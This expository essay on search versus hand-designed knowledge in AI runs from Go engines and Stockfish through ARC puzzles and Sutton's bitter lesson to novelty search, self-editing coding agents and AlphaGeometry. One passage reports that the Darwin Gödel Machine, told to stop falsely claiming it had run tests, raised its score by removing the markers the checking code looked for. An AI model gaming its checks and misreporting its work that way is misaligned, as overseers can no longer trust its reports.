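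A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly 4 billion sequences instead of 1.5 million. Programmers also struggled to write an evaluation function, which scores a position so that the search can stop before the end of the game. The programs of the 1990s contained large collections of hand-written patterns and rules about territory. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur player, gave Many Faces of Go, one of the best of these programs, a head start of 29 stones and still won.

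In 2006 Rémi Coulom and others found a way for Go programs to play without a hand-written evaluation of positions. Their programs played a position out to the end many times with largely random moves, and searched most deeply into the moves that won most often. By 2013 Coulom's program Crazy Stone could beat a professional when given a head start of four stones.

Google's DeepMind added learning with AlphaGo. It trained one neural network on 30 million positions from human games to suggest moves, improved that network by having it play against itself, and trained another to predict the winner. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had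 beaten Lee.

AlphaGo Zero's builders could leave out human knowledge of Go, but the program still needed a search procedure that people had designed. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the network with search. The Elo formula, which converts rating gaps into expected scores, gives the network alone about one win in 200,000 games against the version with search.

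### Stockfish's two evaluation functions

The chess program Stockfish is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment, because its developers changed one part and kept the rest. For its first twelve years it used a hand-written evaluation function, with terms for piece values, king safety, pawn structure and much else. From 2013, volunteers lent their computers to test every proposed change. The new version played the old one, often for tens of thousands of games, and the developers kept the change only if the new version won convincingly.

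Stockfish's developers improved it by local search, making small changes and keeping the ones that helped. It grew stronger year after year and became one of the best chess programs in the world. The developers could measure playing strength quickly and reliably, and many of their changes helped independently of one another.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, using a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The change raised the program's rating by more than 80 Elo points on the same ordinary processors, which means an expected score of about 61 per cent against the previous version. In 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation from the code.

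The network contained about 10 million adjustable numbers. Volunteers could not have tested that many one at a time, but a training algorithm adjusts them all together. So the tuners had missed a much better evaluation function despite years of careful work in a field that strongly favored them. Their work still helped, because Stockfish, using its hand-written evaluation, had scored the millions of positions from which the first network learned.

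DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, had already beaten an older Stockfish in 2018, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. That match is harder to interpret because there is no agreed way to judge whether the two programs had equal computing resources. AlphaZero ran on specialised chips and examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and examined about 60 million.

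### Puzzles designed to measure generality

Stockfish cannot play Go or follow a spoken request. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to test something closer to general intelligence. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he designed the puzzles to resist the memorisation that had helped programs achieve superhuman results in games such as Go.

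Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that all coloured objects fall to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This requires basic concepts such as object, number and symmetry, but no language or facts about the world. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the contests use puzzles that entrants have not seen, so builders cannot keep patching a program until it solves them.

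Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed under the name Icecuber, won the first large contest in 2020. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes his program. Wind wrote 42 functions that change a grid, such as one that erases a colour. Versions for different colours and other settings brought the total to 142. The program tried chains of up to four functions and looked for one that turned the first grid into the second in every example. For instance, a chain might separate the objects, select the largest, crop the grid to it and reflect the result.

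With 142 choices at each step, there are about 407 million four-step chains. Wind made the search feasible by storing the grids each step produced instead of the chains, so the program could build on an intermediate result without recomputing it. He also allowed only functions that take a single grid. If a function could combine two grids, a program with 1,000 stored grids would have a million pairs to try.

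In 2020, Icecuber used brute-force search over hand-written operations to solve 20.6 per cent of the hidden puzzles in a test designed to measure generality. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1 per cent that year, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024).

The winners did not see this as progress towards general intelligence. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) quotes Wind: "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI". The second-placed program used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate solutions, to combine 50 hand-written operations. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* describes such a search as unlikely to come near human performance, even with many more operations.

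Arithmetic gives that doubt some support. Doubling Wind's 142 variants would have produced 16 times as many chains of four to search. Keeping 142 variants but allowing eight steps would have produced about 1.7 × 10^17 chains. At a million chains a second, trying all the original chains of four would take seven minutes, but trying the chains of eight would take about 5,200 years. Better heuristics could cut these numbers, although somebody would have to find them. More computing power did help for a while, and Chollet and colleagues mention a later brute-force entry that reached 40 per cent.

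### ARC-AGI-2 and the rise of learned systems

The 2020 entries solved different puzzles, and together they solved 49 per cent of the hidden set. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, concluded that nearly half the puzzles might be solvable by exhaustive search and so be of little use for measuring general intelligence. They therefore designed a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and renamed the original ARC-AGI-1. Puzzles in the new set often combine several rules or require steps that each depend on the result of the last. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape.

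Icecuber scored 1.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, or about two puzzles in 120. The designers had chosen puzzles that would defeat brute-force search, which weakens the low score as evidence against hand-written operations. Learned systems did hardly any better at first. OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5 per cent as noise.

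Learned systems have since nearly solved the set. The *Results* table from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent on 17 November 2026.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Icecuber | 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| The ARChitects, contest winners | 2024 | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium setting | 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% |
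| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Icecuber's score of 17.0 per cent differs from its 20.6 per cent in the 2020 contest because the hidden puzzles were different.

This rise came when teams let a model adapt to each puzzle, either by searching through possible solutions or by training a little further on the puzzle's own examples. Learning alone had not been enough before that. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 only reached about 34 per cent. Recent neural networks can still score poorly. ARC Prize lists an NVIDIA model from October 2026, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 22.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, barely ahead of Icecuber.

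Hand-written operations looked like the better of the two approaches on ARC in 2020, and the two looked even on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Neither result was a good guide to how the methods would develop. Defenders of hand-written programs can fairly point out that nobody seems to have spent comparable money on a hand-written solver for ARC-AGI-2.

The systems differ greatly in cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a limit for contest entries of $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle. In late 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle, nearly 50,000 times as much. At $200 per puzzle, it scored 76 per cent. Within the contest limits, learned systems still beat Icecuber, but by less. The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Self-reported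 results made comparison harder still because teams tested under different conditions. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that ARC Prize began to verify scores itself for that reason.

ARC Prize gives the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100 per cent because at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. But the average tester did much worse. Chollet and colleagues report that people completed 66 per cent of the test grids they attempted, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the figure comparable with a model's score is about 53 per cent. The best models therefore score well above a typical person on these puzzles.

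That does not make them generally intelligent. Even when GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, a later test with interactive games, ARC Prize warned against that inference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* because the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". Developers can also train their models on the public puzzles and on thousands of similar ones. The more telling contrast is that people use GPT-6.2 to write prose and computer code, while all of Wind's functions operate on coloured grids, and any other subject would need new functions.

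### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision show a general pattern. He says that building researchers' own knowledge into a program helps in the short term but later "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and that a breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation, through search or learning.

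Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. If the available power doubles every two years, a method that can use it has 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A team that writes rules at a constant rate has only twice as many rules after twenty years as after ten. Sutton thinks researchers still write rules because rules bring visible gains within the span of a project. If he is right, those gains are a deceptive objective, meaning that pursuing them can lead researchers away from the methods that would work better in the long run.

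Some of Sutton's cases support his argument less clearly than he suggests. He describes the ARPA speech contest as a win for statistical methods over human knowledge, but Harpy's network consisted largely of hand-written grammar and pronunciations. Statistical recognisers became dominant in the following decade. Deep Blue searched up to 200 million positions a second, but its evaluation function also had about 8,000 hand-chosen features. Sutton's examples are also all ones where search or learning won, and he leaves out tasks where programs full of explicit rules are still the best available, such as checking the design of a computer chip.

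The lesson is also less critical of the symbolic tradition than many readers assume. Search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, and it was central to Newell and Simon's work. He objects to putting the contents of human minds into programs by hand, an objection that applies much more to Cyc than to a theorem prover.

Language models are an awkward case because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from text that people wrote. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said it was an open question whether they were an instance of the bitter lesson. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and said this would be another instance of it. Language models have since improved a great deal, partly through training in which they try problems and receive rewards, so the line between the two kinds of system is less clear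 than it was. Even a model trained only on text differs from Cyc in that nobody had to formalise the text one statement at a time, which is the difference that matters most for the objection.

### Where the human work went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within days that the human work had moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks, then the standard method for labelling images, succeeded because people built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose each network's structure, training method and training examples. Brooks considered it "sleight of hand" to call this learning without human knowledge.

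Brooks thought the networks would do better with more built-in knowledge. One network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different light. Brooks also wanted to count all the resources a method uses, including electricity. A self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, compared with 20 watts for a human brain.

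In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested part of this by training image classifiers with much less built-in structure than a convolutional network has. The classifiers did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million. So a network can learn what Brooks thought people should build in, as Sutton would expect, but it needs many more examples, which is the drawback Brooks had in mind.

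Brooks is right that people design much of every learned system, but some of what they design applies far more widely than the rest. The assumption that objects can appear anywhere holds for nearly every photograph, so a designer makes it once, whereas MYCIN's rule about bacteria that grow in chains helps with only one kind of question. As a comment under Brooks's post puts it, the aim is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

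Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs such as Stockfish, is hand-designed knowledge of this broad kind. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is considering a second move. If it finds one reply that would make it lose its queen for nothing, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies. With 35 moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead means examining about 2.3 trillion sequences. Alpha-beta search provably reaches the same decision, and it needs only about 3 million of those sequences if it happens to examine the best moves first. The method doesn't rely on anything specific to chess, so it also works for draughts.

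Wind's 42 functions lie somewhere in between. They work on many puzzles he had not seen, so he had captured something general about grids. They are also evidence against the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that no prior knowledge or previously learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1. But they solved only a fifth of the puzzles in one set and almost none in the next.

Katherine Bailey's *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) answered both Sutton and Brooks. *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, an issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed that sides mostly with Brooks and Bailey, explains the worry in her title. In computer vision and speech recognition, a better score means a better product. But when the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence", researchers may learn a great deal from their scores that doesn't help them reach it. This worry applies equally to a builder encouraged by Icecuber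 and one encouraged by GPT-6.2.

### Whether people can engineer complex systems without search

AI safety researchers have debated a broader version of Sutton's claim, in which "search" includes training neural networks. Some argue that very capable people spent decades trying to engineer sophisticated AI without search, and had little success until they used search on a very large scale. If they are right, most of the field's history is evidence against trying to build powerful AI by design alone.

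The reply to this objection is that engineers design many complex things, such as bridges and operating systems, without trying millions of variants. Around 2019 self-driving cars were a good example within AI, since people had designed most of the software and used search mainly for perception and parts of planning. That example has since weakened. In 2024 Tesla announced that a neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its driver-assistance software.

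Another reason bridges are a poor guide to intelligence is that nobody has a theory for the parts of a mind comparable to the one engineers have for the parts of a bridge. An engineer can calculate the load on each beam before construction and be confident that sound parts, properly joined, will hold. Where such a theory exists, as it does for alpha-beta search, people get the design right without trial and error.

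Search still requires design. People have to choose what to search, because searching all possible programs, as Levin's method does, would take far too long. They also have to choose how to score the results. A chess game ends with a result that can serve as the score, and every ARC puzzle has a correct answer, but people would have to devise a score for general intelligence.

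## Experiments in open-ended search

Nobody has devised a good score for general intelligence, and some researchers have tried to do without one. They use open-ended search, an automatic process that keeps producing new designs and building on them without a fixed final target. This suggests one reply to the objection, which is that a search that keeps designs even when they look like steps backwards might reach a general design that hand-tuning cannot. The reply doesn't defend hand design, since the automatic process does the searching instead of the builders.

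### Evolution as an existence proof

Biological evolution produced human beings without a plan or a test for intelligence. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) therefore describes the automatic generation of intelligence as "the only approach that we are certain can work".

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine two arguments based on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. The first is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, engineers should not find it extremely difficult to do so. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast enough computers. Both arguments assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, and the existence of humans is poor evidence for that assumption.

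Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on one in 10^1000. Either way, everyone who wonders how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. If the universe is large enough to contain such people in both cases, the observation that intelligence evolved on our planet has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so by Bayes's theorem it doesn't change the odds between them.

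How much this damages the arguments depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. On one view, the self-indication assumption, they should favour hypotheses under which more observers exist. That strongly supports the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, with almost no need for fossil evidence. On other views, the case depends on details of the historical record, such as abilities that evolved several times independently. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that these details rule out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could be exceptionally hard to evolve.

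Shulman and Bostrom also estimate how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each has 10^5 neurons, a generous figure, and other animals add a factor of ten, there are 10^25 neurons to simulate. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3, or 10^37, operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16, and a machine a million times faster would still take 10^15 years. Allowing for simpler and more detailed neuron models, they give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, although the inputs they list seem to put the lower end nearer 10^34.

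Engineers could avoid much of evolution's work, such as the race between immune systems and parasites and the repeated production of mutations that always kill. Shulman and Bostrom say this might save 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that they cannot tell which. A saving of 25 would reduce the 10^37 to 10^12, which an ordinary computer can manage, but a saving of 5 would leave 10^32, which is still hopeless.

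### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

One way to make a search cheaper is to change what it rewards. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested novelty search, which ignores the goal and works as follows:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour. For a robot in a maze, this is the place where it ends up.
2. Compare that behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
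3. Score the candidate by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Let the candidates with the highest scores reproduce, with random changes, and repeat.

The score of a candidate x is

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + ... + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. In the maze, dist was the squared distance between two finishing points. A robot that stops 1 unit from each of its neighbours scores 1, and a robot that stops 10 units from each of its neighbours scores 100, even if it is further from the exit. After many robots have finished in the same dead end, another one gains almost nothing by going there.

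A small neural network steered each simulated robot, using six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. An algorithm called NEAT evolved these networks, starting with small ones and gradually adding neurons and connections. Lehman and Stanley kept NEAT's settings the same and changed only the scoring rule. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, which made closeness to the goal a deceptive objective.

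| Scoring rule | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs solved | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty of the finishing point | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | |
| Novelty of the distance from the goal | | 11 of 40 | |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than assigning random scores. When novelty search solved that maze, it needed about 35,000 trials on average. Novelty search and rewarding closeness both always solved the medium maze, but novelty search was three times as fast.

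The last row shows that the kind of novelty matters. A search that records only how far a robot finishes from the goal cannot distinguish robots in opposite corners if their distances match, so it can overlook one that has found the way round.

Novelty search nearly always failed when robots could leave the maze, because they could always do something new by stopping somewhere else in the empty space outside. This matters for general intelligence because programs are in a similar position. A program can always print a string that no earlier program has printed. Novelty search therefore needs people to supply a description of behaviour in which the easy ways of being new soon run out.

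Lehman and Stanley agree that the choice of description needs care and that novelty search doesn't solve every problem. But they found that the description didn't have to be exact. With the maze divided into only 16 squares, novelty search still succeeded, though it took about three times as long. It also worked when they recorded 200 positions along each robot's path. In a separate experiment, it produced two-legged walkers that went further than walkers selected for distance.

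### Clune's case for generating AI automatically

Clune contrasts two ways to build general AI. On the manual path, researchers discover the parts of an intelligent machine one by one, then somebody combines them. He places most machine learning research on this path, along with the early work on logic, because a typical paper introduces or refines a single part, such as a kind of memory. Combining the parts is hard because one version of a part may work well only with certain versions of others.

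The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of the design as possible. It would search for neural network structures, learning rules, and training environments. Clune thinks environments are the hardest and least-studied part. They limit what a program can learn, so one that plays only Go will never learn to write poetry.

He doesn't propose to define intelligence and select for it. Following Stanley and Lehman, he points out that a search starting from bacteria would get no help from IQ tests, since every bacterium would fail. He adds that such a test would probably reward the wrong steps later on. Engineers who set out to heat food faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came from work on radar.

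Clune's evidence that learning will replace hand design comes mainly from computer vision. People first wrote whole vision programs, then wrote only the detectors for edges and textures, and from about 2012 let networks learn those too. He expects the design of learning systems to shift from hand design to learning as well. He thinks automatic design is more likely to succeed first, though he is highly uncertain, and expects manual design to produce more useful systems in the meantime.

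The language models that followed don't fit neatly into either path, because people designed their networks and training methods but most of their abilities came from the data.

### Searches for obstacle courses and learning rules

Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley had begun work on generating environments in 2019 with the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET. It varies simulated obstacle courses along with the two-legged walkers that cross them. Random changes make the ground rougher, the gaps wider or the stumps taller. POET keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones. It trains each walker to travel further on its own course, and regularly tries walkers on one another's courses.

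These transfers helped walkers that had stopped improving. One walker had learned to shuffle over flat ground with its knees bent. Its descendant had to stand up on a course with stumps, and when POET moved that descendant back to the flat ground, it did better than the original. POET also produced walkers for some courses that the same training method could not solve directly, even when the researchers first trained walkers on a series of gradually harder courses. But POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, and it eventually ran out of new challenges. In 2020 the team gave it a more flexible way to describe terrain.

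AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, searches for learning algorithms. Its candidates are short programs built from a set of about 65 basic mathematical operations. Each has one function to set up memory, one to predict and one to learn. The search begins with a population of empty programs. It repeatedly takes a random sample of the population, copies the most accurate program in the sample with a random edit, and discards the oldest program in the population.

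Starting from nothing, AutoML-Zero rediscovered small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts each connection to reduce the error. It then added known refinements, such as averaging the network's connection strengths over time. Its best program told two kinds of small image apart with 84.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.2 per cent for a simple hand-designed network. Even for simple linear problems, as few as one in 10^12 possible programs could be acceptable. The search still succeeded because it could test thousands of tiny programs a second on each processor, which would be impossible with programs that take hours to evaluate.

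In *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a machine-discovered rule for reinforcement learning. The rule is a neural network that takes an agent's recent experience as input and produces targets, and the agent adjusts its actions and predictions towards them. The system trained many agents on many games and adjusted the rule to increase the reward they earned. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat all earlier rules on those games, and it also beat several leading ones on games not used in the search.

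This is a much stronger result than AutoML-Zero's, but the search was local rather than open-ended. It had a fixed measure of success and improved the rule in many small steps, in a space that Oh and colleagues had chosen and where such steps helped. Its success is evidence for automatic search, but not for the idea that a search must abandon its objective.

### Language models that edit programs

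Random edits broke most of EURISKO's longer rules. A language model trained on code can propose edits that mostly make sense. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to a system called Evolution through Large Models.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works this way. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the results automatically. DeepMind's Gemini models propose edits, and a database keeps a varied set of good programs as starting points for further edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

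AlphaEvolve also wrote a heuristic for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. The heuristic is short, and DeepMind preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. An automatic search can therefore produce the kind of rule that builders of symbolic systems used to tune by hand. AlphaEvolve's designers say its main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which rules out using it to search for general intelligence.

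The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, searches for better versions of itself by editing its own code. It is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. It tests each change on programming tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help. It keeps the working versions in an archive and can return to any of them, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report in *Hyperagents* (2026) that its score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent in 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, its score rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

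Some of the best version's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a local search would have discarded them. But the score could also mislead. When the researchers asked the system to stop falsely claiming to have run tests, one version raised its score by removing the markers that the checking code looked for. EURISKO's H59 had raised its worth in much the same way.

A version's score may also be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with identifying this mismatch. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with the exact value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine, but a real system has to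 estimate it from the few descendants it has tried.

Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents are the most ambitious successor from 2026. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, hand-written code turned the test results into instructions about what to improve, and the system could not change that code. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task with the part that makes improvements, and it can edit both. The researchers tried it on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and on writing the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot. These are median scores on unseen tests over five runs:

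| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as written for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from zero in paper review overstates the improvement, because the starting agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from learning the right one. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-customised version was not statistically significant. Still, by matching that version, the system did for itself the customisation that people would otherwise have had to do for each subject.

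During the search, the robot's task was to walk forwards. In the final test, it had to raise its body as high as possible. The hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that made it jump, while the customised version often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall, which is a local optimum.

The comparison without an archive is weaker evidence for open-ended search than it appears. In that version, each new agent replaced its parent even when it was worse, whereas ordinary hill-climbing would have kept the parent. The experiment therefore shows that an archive is better than drifting from one version to the next, but not how much better it is than hill-climbing.

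Zhang and colleagues then applied the improvers that had developed on these two subjects to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, these improvers produced graders that scored 0.630, while the original improver made no progress. Transferring only the improver, without the part that did the old tasks, worked almost as well. The improvers had developed methods that are useful in any subject, such as keeping records of which changes had helped.

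This is the kind of evidence needed to answer the objection, since work on earlier subjects reduced the work needed for a new one. But the advantage shrank when the agents could keep improving themselves. After 200 rounds, agents with a transferred start scored 0.640 and those without one scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What people still supplied

None of these searches began without human choices:

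| System | Source of new variants | What people chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| POET | Random changes to courses, training for walkers | The walker's body, the kinds of obstacle, the limits on difficulty |
| AutoML-Zero | Random edits | The 65 operations, the three functions, the tasks |
| Oh and colleagues' rule | Gradient descent | The form of the rule, the agents' networks, the games |
| AlphaEvolve | Language models | The problem, the evaluator, the starting program |
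| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model | The tests, the rules of the archive, the method for choosing what to improve |
| Hyperagents | A language model | The tests, the rules of the archive, the starting agent |

The premises of the objection therefore apply to these systems too. Their designers chose a design space and cannot show that a generally intelligent design is reachable in it. Zhang and colleagues note that hyperagents can write any program because they work in Python. EURISKO could also write any program in Lisp, but that did not help it find the right ones.

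Clune accepts that researchers may have to provide some "materials", such as the kinds of neuron in a network, and expects later searches to choose those too. This is a fair reply, because choosing a kind of neuron takes far less work than writing a million facts about the world. But people who add a second search to improve the first have to design the second. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this regress by letting the improver edit itself. In their main experiments, though, hyperagents could not change how the system scored them or which of them became parents. The researchers kept these parts fixed for stability and safety, and report early results in which the system also adjusts how it chooses parents.

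The three systems that use language models also rely on people's earlier work, because their models had already learned from a vast amount of human code and text, including descriptions of how programmers find and fix faults. AutoML-Zero and POET began with far less human knowledge, and they produced small classifiers and simulated walkers. No experiment has yet started from almost nothing and produced results as broad as a language model's.

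The language model stayed the same throughout each run, so the improvement within a run came from the code around it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) identifies a limit on such improvement. If the model and all other outside resources stay fixed, one unchanging program with the same resources could simulate the whole self-editing process. Self-editing therefore can't solve a problem that no unchanging program with those resources could solve. This is a limit on what is computable at all, and a system could improve enormously in speed and reliability before reaching it. The limit doesn't apply if the environment keeps supplying new information.

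No one has yet shown that any of these systems can improve without limit. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Their runs used fixed sets of tasks and lasted at most 200 rounds. They suggest that a future version generate new tasks as it improves, as Clune had proposed.

Older experiments give some reason for caution about longer runs. Lehman and Stanley describe Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s in which self-copying programs competed for a computer's resources. Parasites evolved, then programs that were immune to them. But novelty was hard to sustain in Tierra and similar worlds, even though none had a target that would end the search once reached.

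### How the route shapes what a search finds

An ordinary search and an open-ended one may produce different designs even if they reach the same behaviour. The essay *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, each produced by a small network that calculated the colour of every point from its position. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the parents of the next generation, with no target except whatever looked interesting. The researchers gave the other network the same structure and random starting connections, then trained it by gradient descent to draw the finished Picbreeder skull, and the two pictures look identical.

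The difference appeared when the researchers varied one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one connection changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while most of the symmetry survived. In the trained copy, every change distorted the skull meaninglessly. Kumar and colleagues say the copy has a "fractured entangled representation", meaning that it stores one idea, such as the shape of both halves of a face, in separate pieces, and that unrelated features interfere with one another.

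They attribute the difference largely to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a face, and had eyes and a mouth before they looked like a skull. Later pictures inherited that organisation. The trained copy was optimised directly to match the final image and learned the two sides separately. Both networks would score perfectly on a test that compared only their pictures, although the evolved network is a much better starting point for drawing a new face.

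The evolutionary algorithm alone does not explain Picbreeder's result. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley ran the same algorithm without visitors to guide it, setting particular pictures as targets. Its versions of the skull were still poor after 30,000 generations, and when it did match a picture, its networks were more bloated than the originals.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned to add separately for each group of things. Three trials are not many, and GPT-4 did not make this mistake. The researchers reply that better answers do not show better internal organisation, as the copied skull demonstrates. That is true, but it also means that tests of behaviour can't confirm their suspicion. They examined only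 a few small picture networks closely and do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better in general. They also accept that enough data might solve the problem.

Picbreeder also relied on people at every step. Its visitors liked symmetry, recognised a face when one began to appear, and changed their aims when something better turned up. An automatic version needs a substitute for that judgement. Several recent systems use a language model, which learned from human writing what people find interesting.

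## Systems that join symbolic formalisms to learned models

Language models have also become parts of programs that reason in logic. Some of these hybrid systems, which combine a learned model with a symbolic formalism, are among the most impressive in AI, and defenders of symbolic AI can reasonably claim some of the credit. But the builders of early symbolic systems supplied by hand both the formalism, with its knowledge, and the heuristics that guided the search. How much credit symbolic AI deserves for the hybrids depends on which of those parts still come from people.

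### AlphaGeometry's new points

Proofs in geometry often need a point that is not in the original diagram. For example, one way to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with equal sides AB and AC is to add D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, and the result follows. The problem statement does not include D, and infinitely many other points could be added.

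Trieu Trinh and colleagues described Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry in *Nature* in January 2024. It works in three steps:

1. A symbolic engine applies hand-written rules of geometry and algebra to the diagram until it can derive nothing new.
2. If the engine has not reached the goal, a language model proposes a new point.
3. The engine adds the point and starts again.

To train the model, the team generated random diagrams, had the engine derive facts from them, and traced each fact back to the points used in its proof. When a proof needed a point that the statement of the fact did not, the model learned to propose that point. This method produced 100 million training examples without using human proofs, and about 9 million of the examples included an added point.

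The team compared several ways of solving 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils:

| Method | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Best earlier program | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
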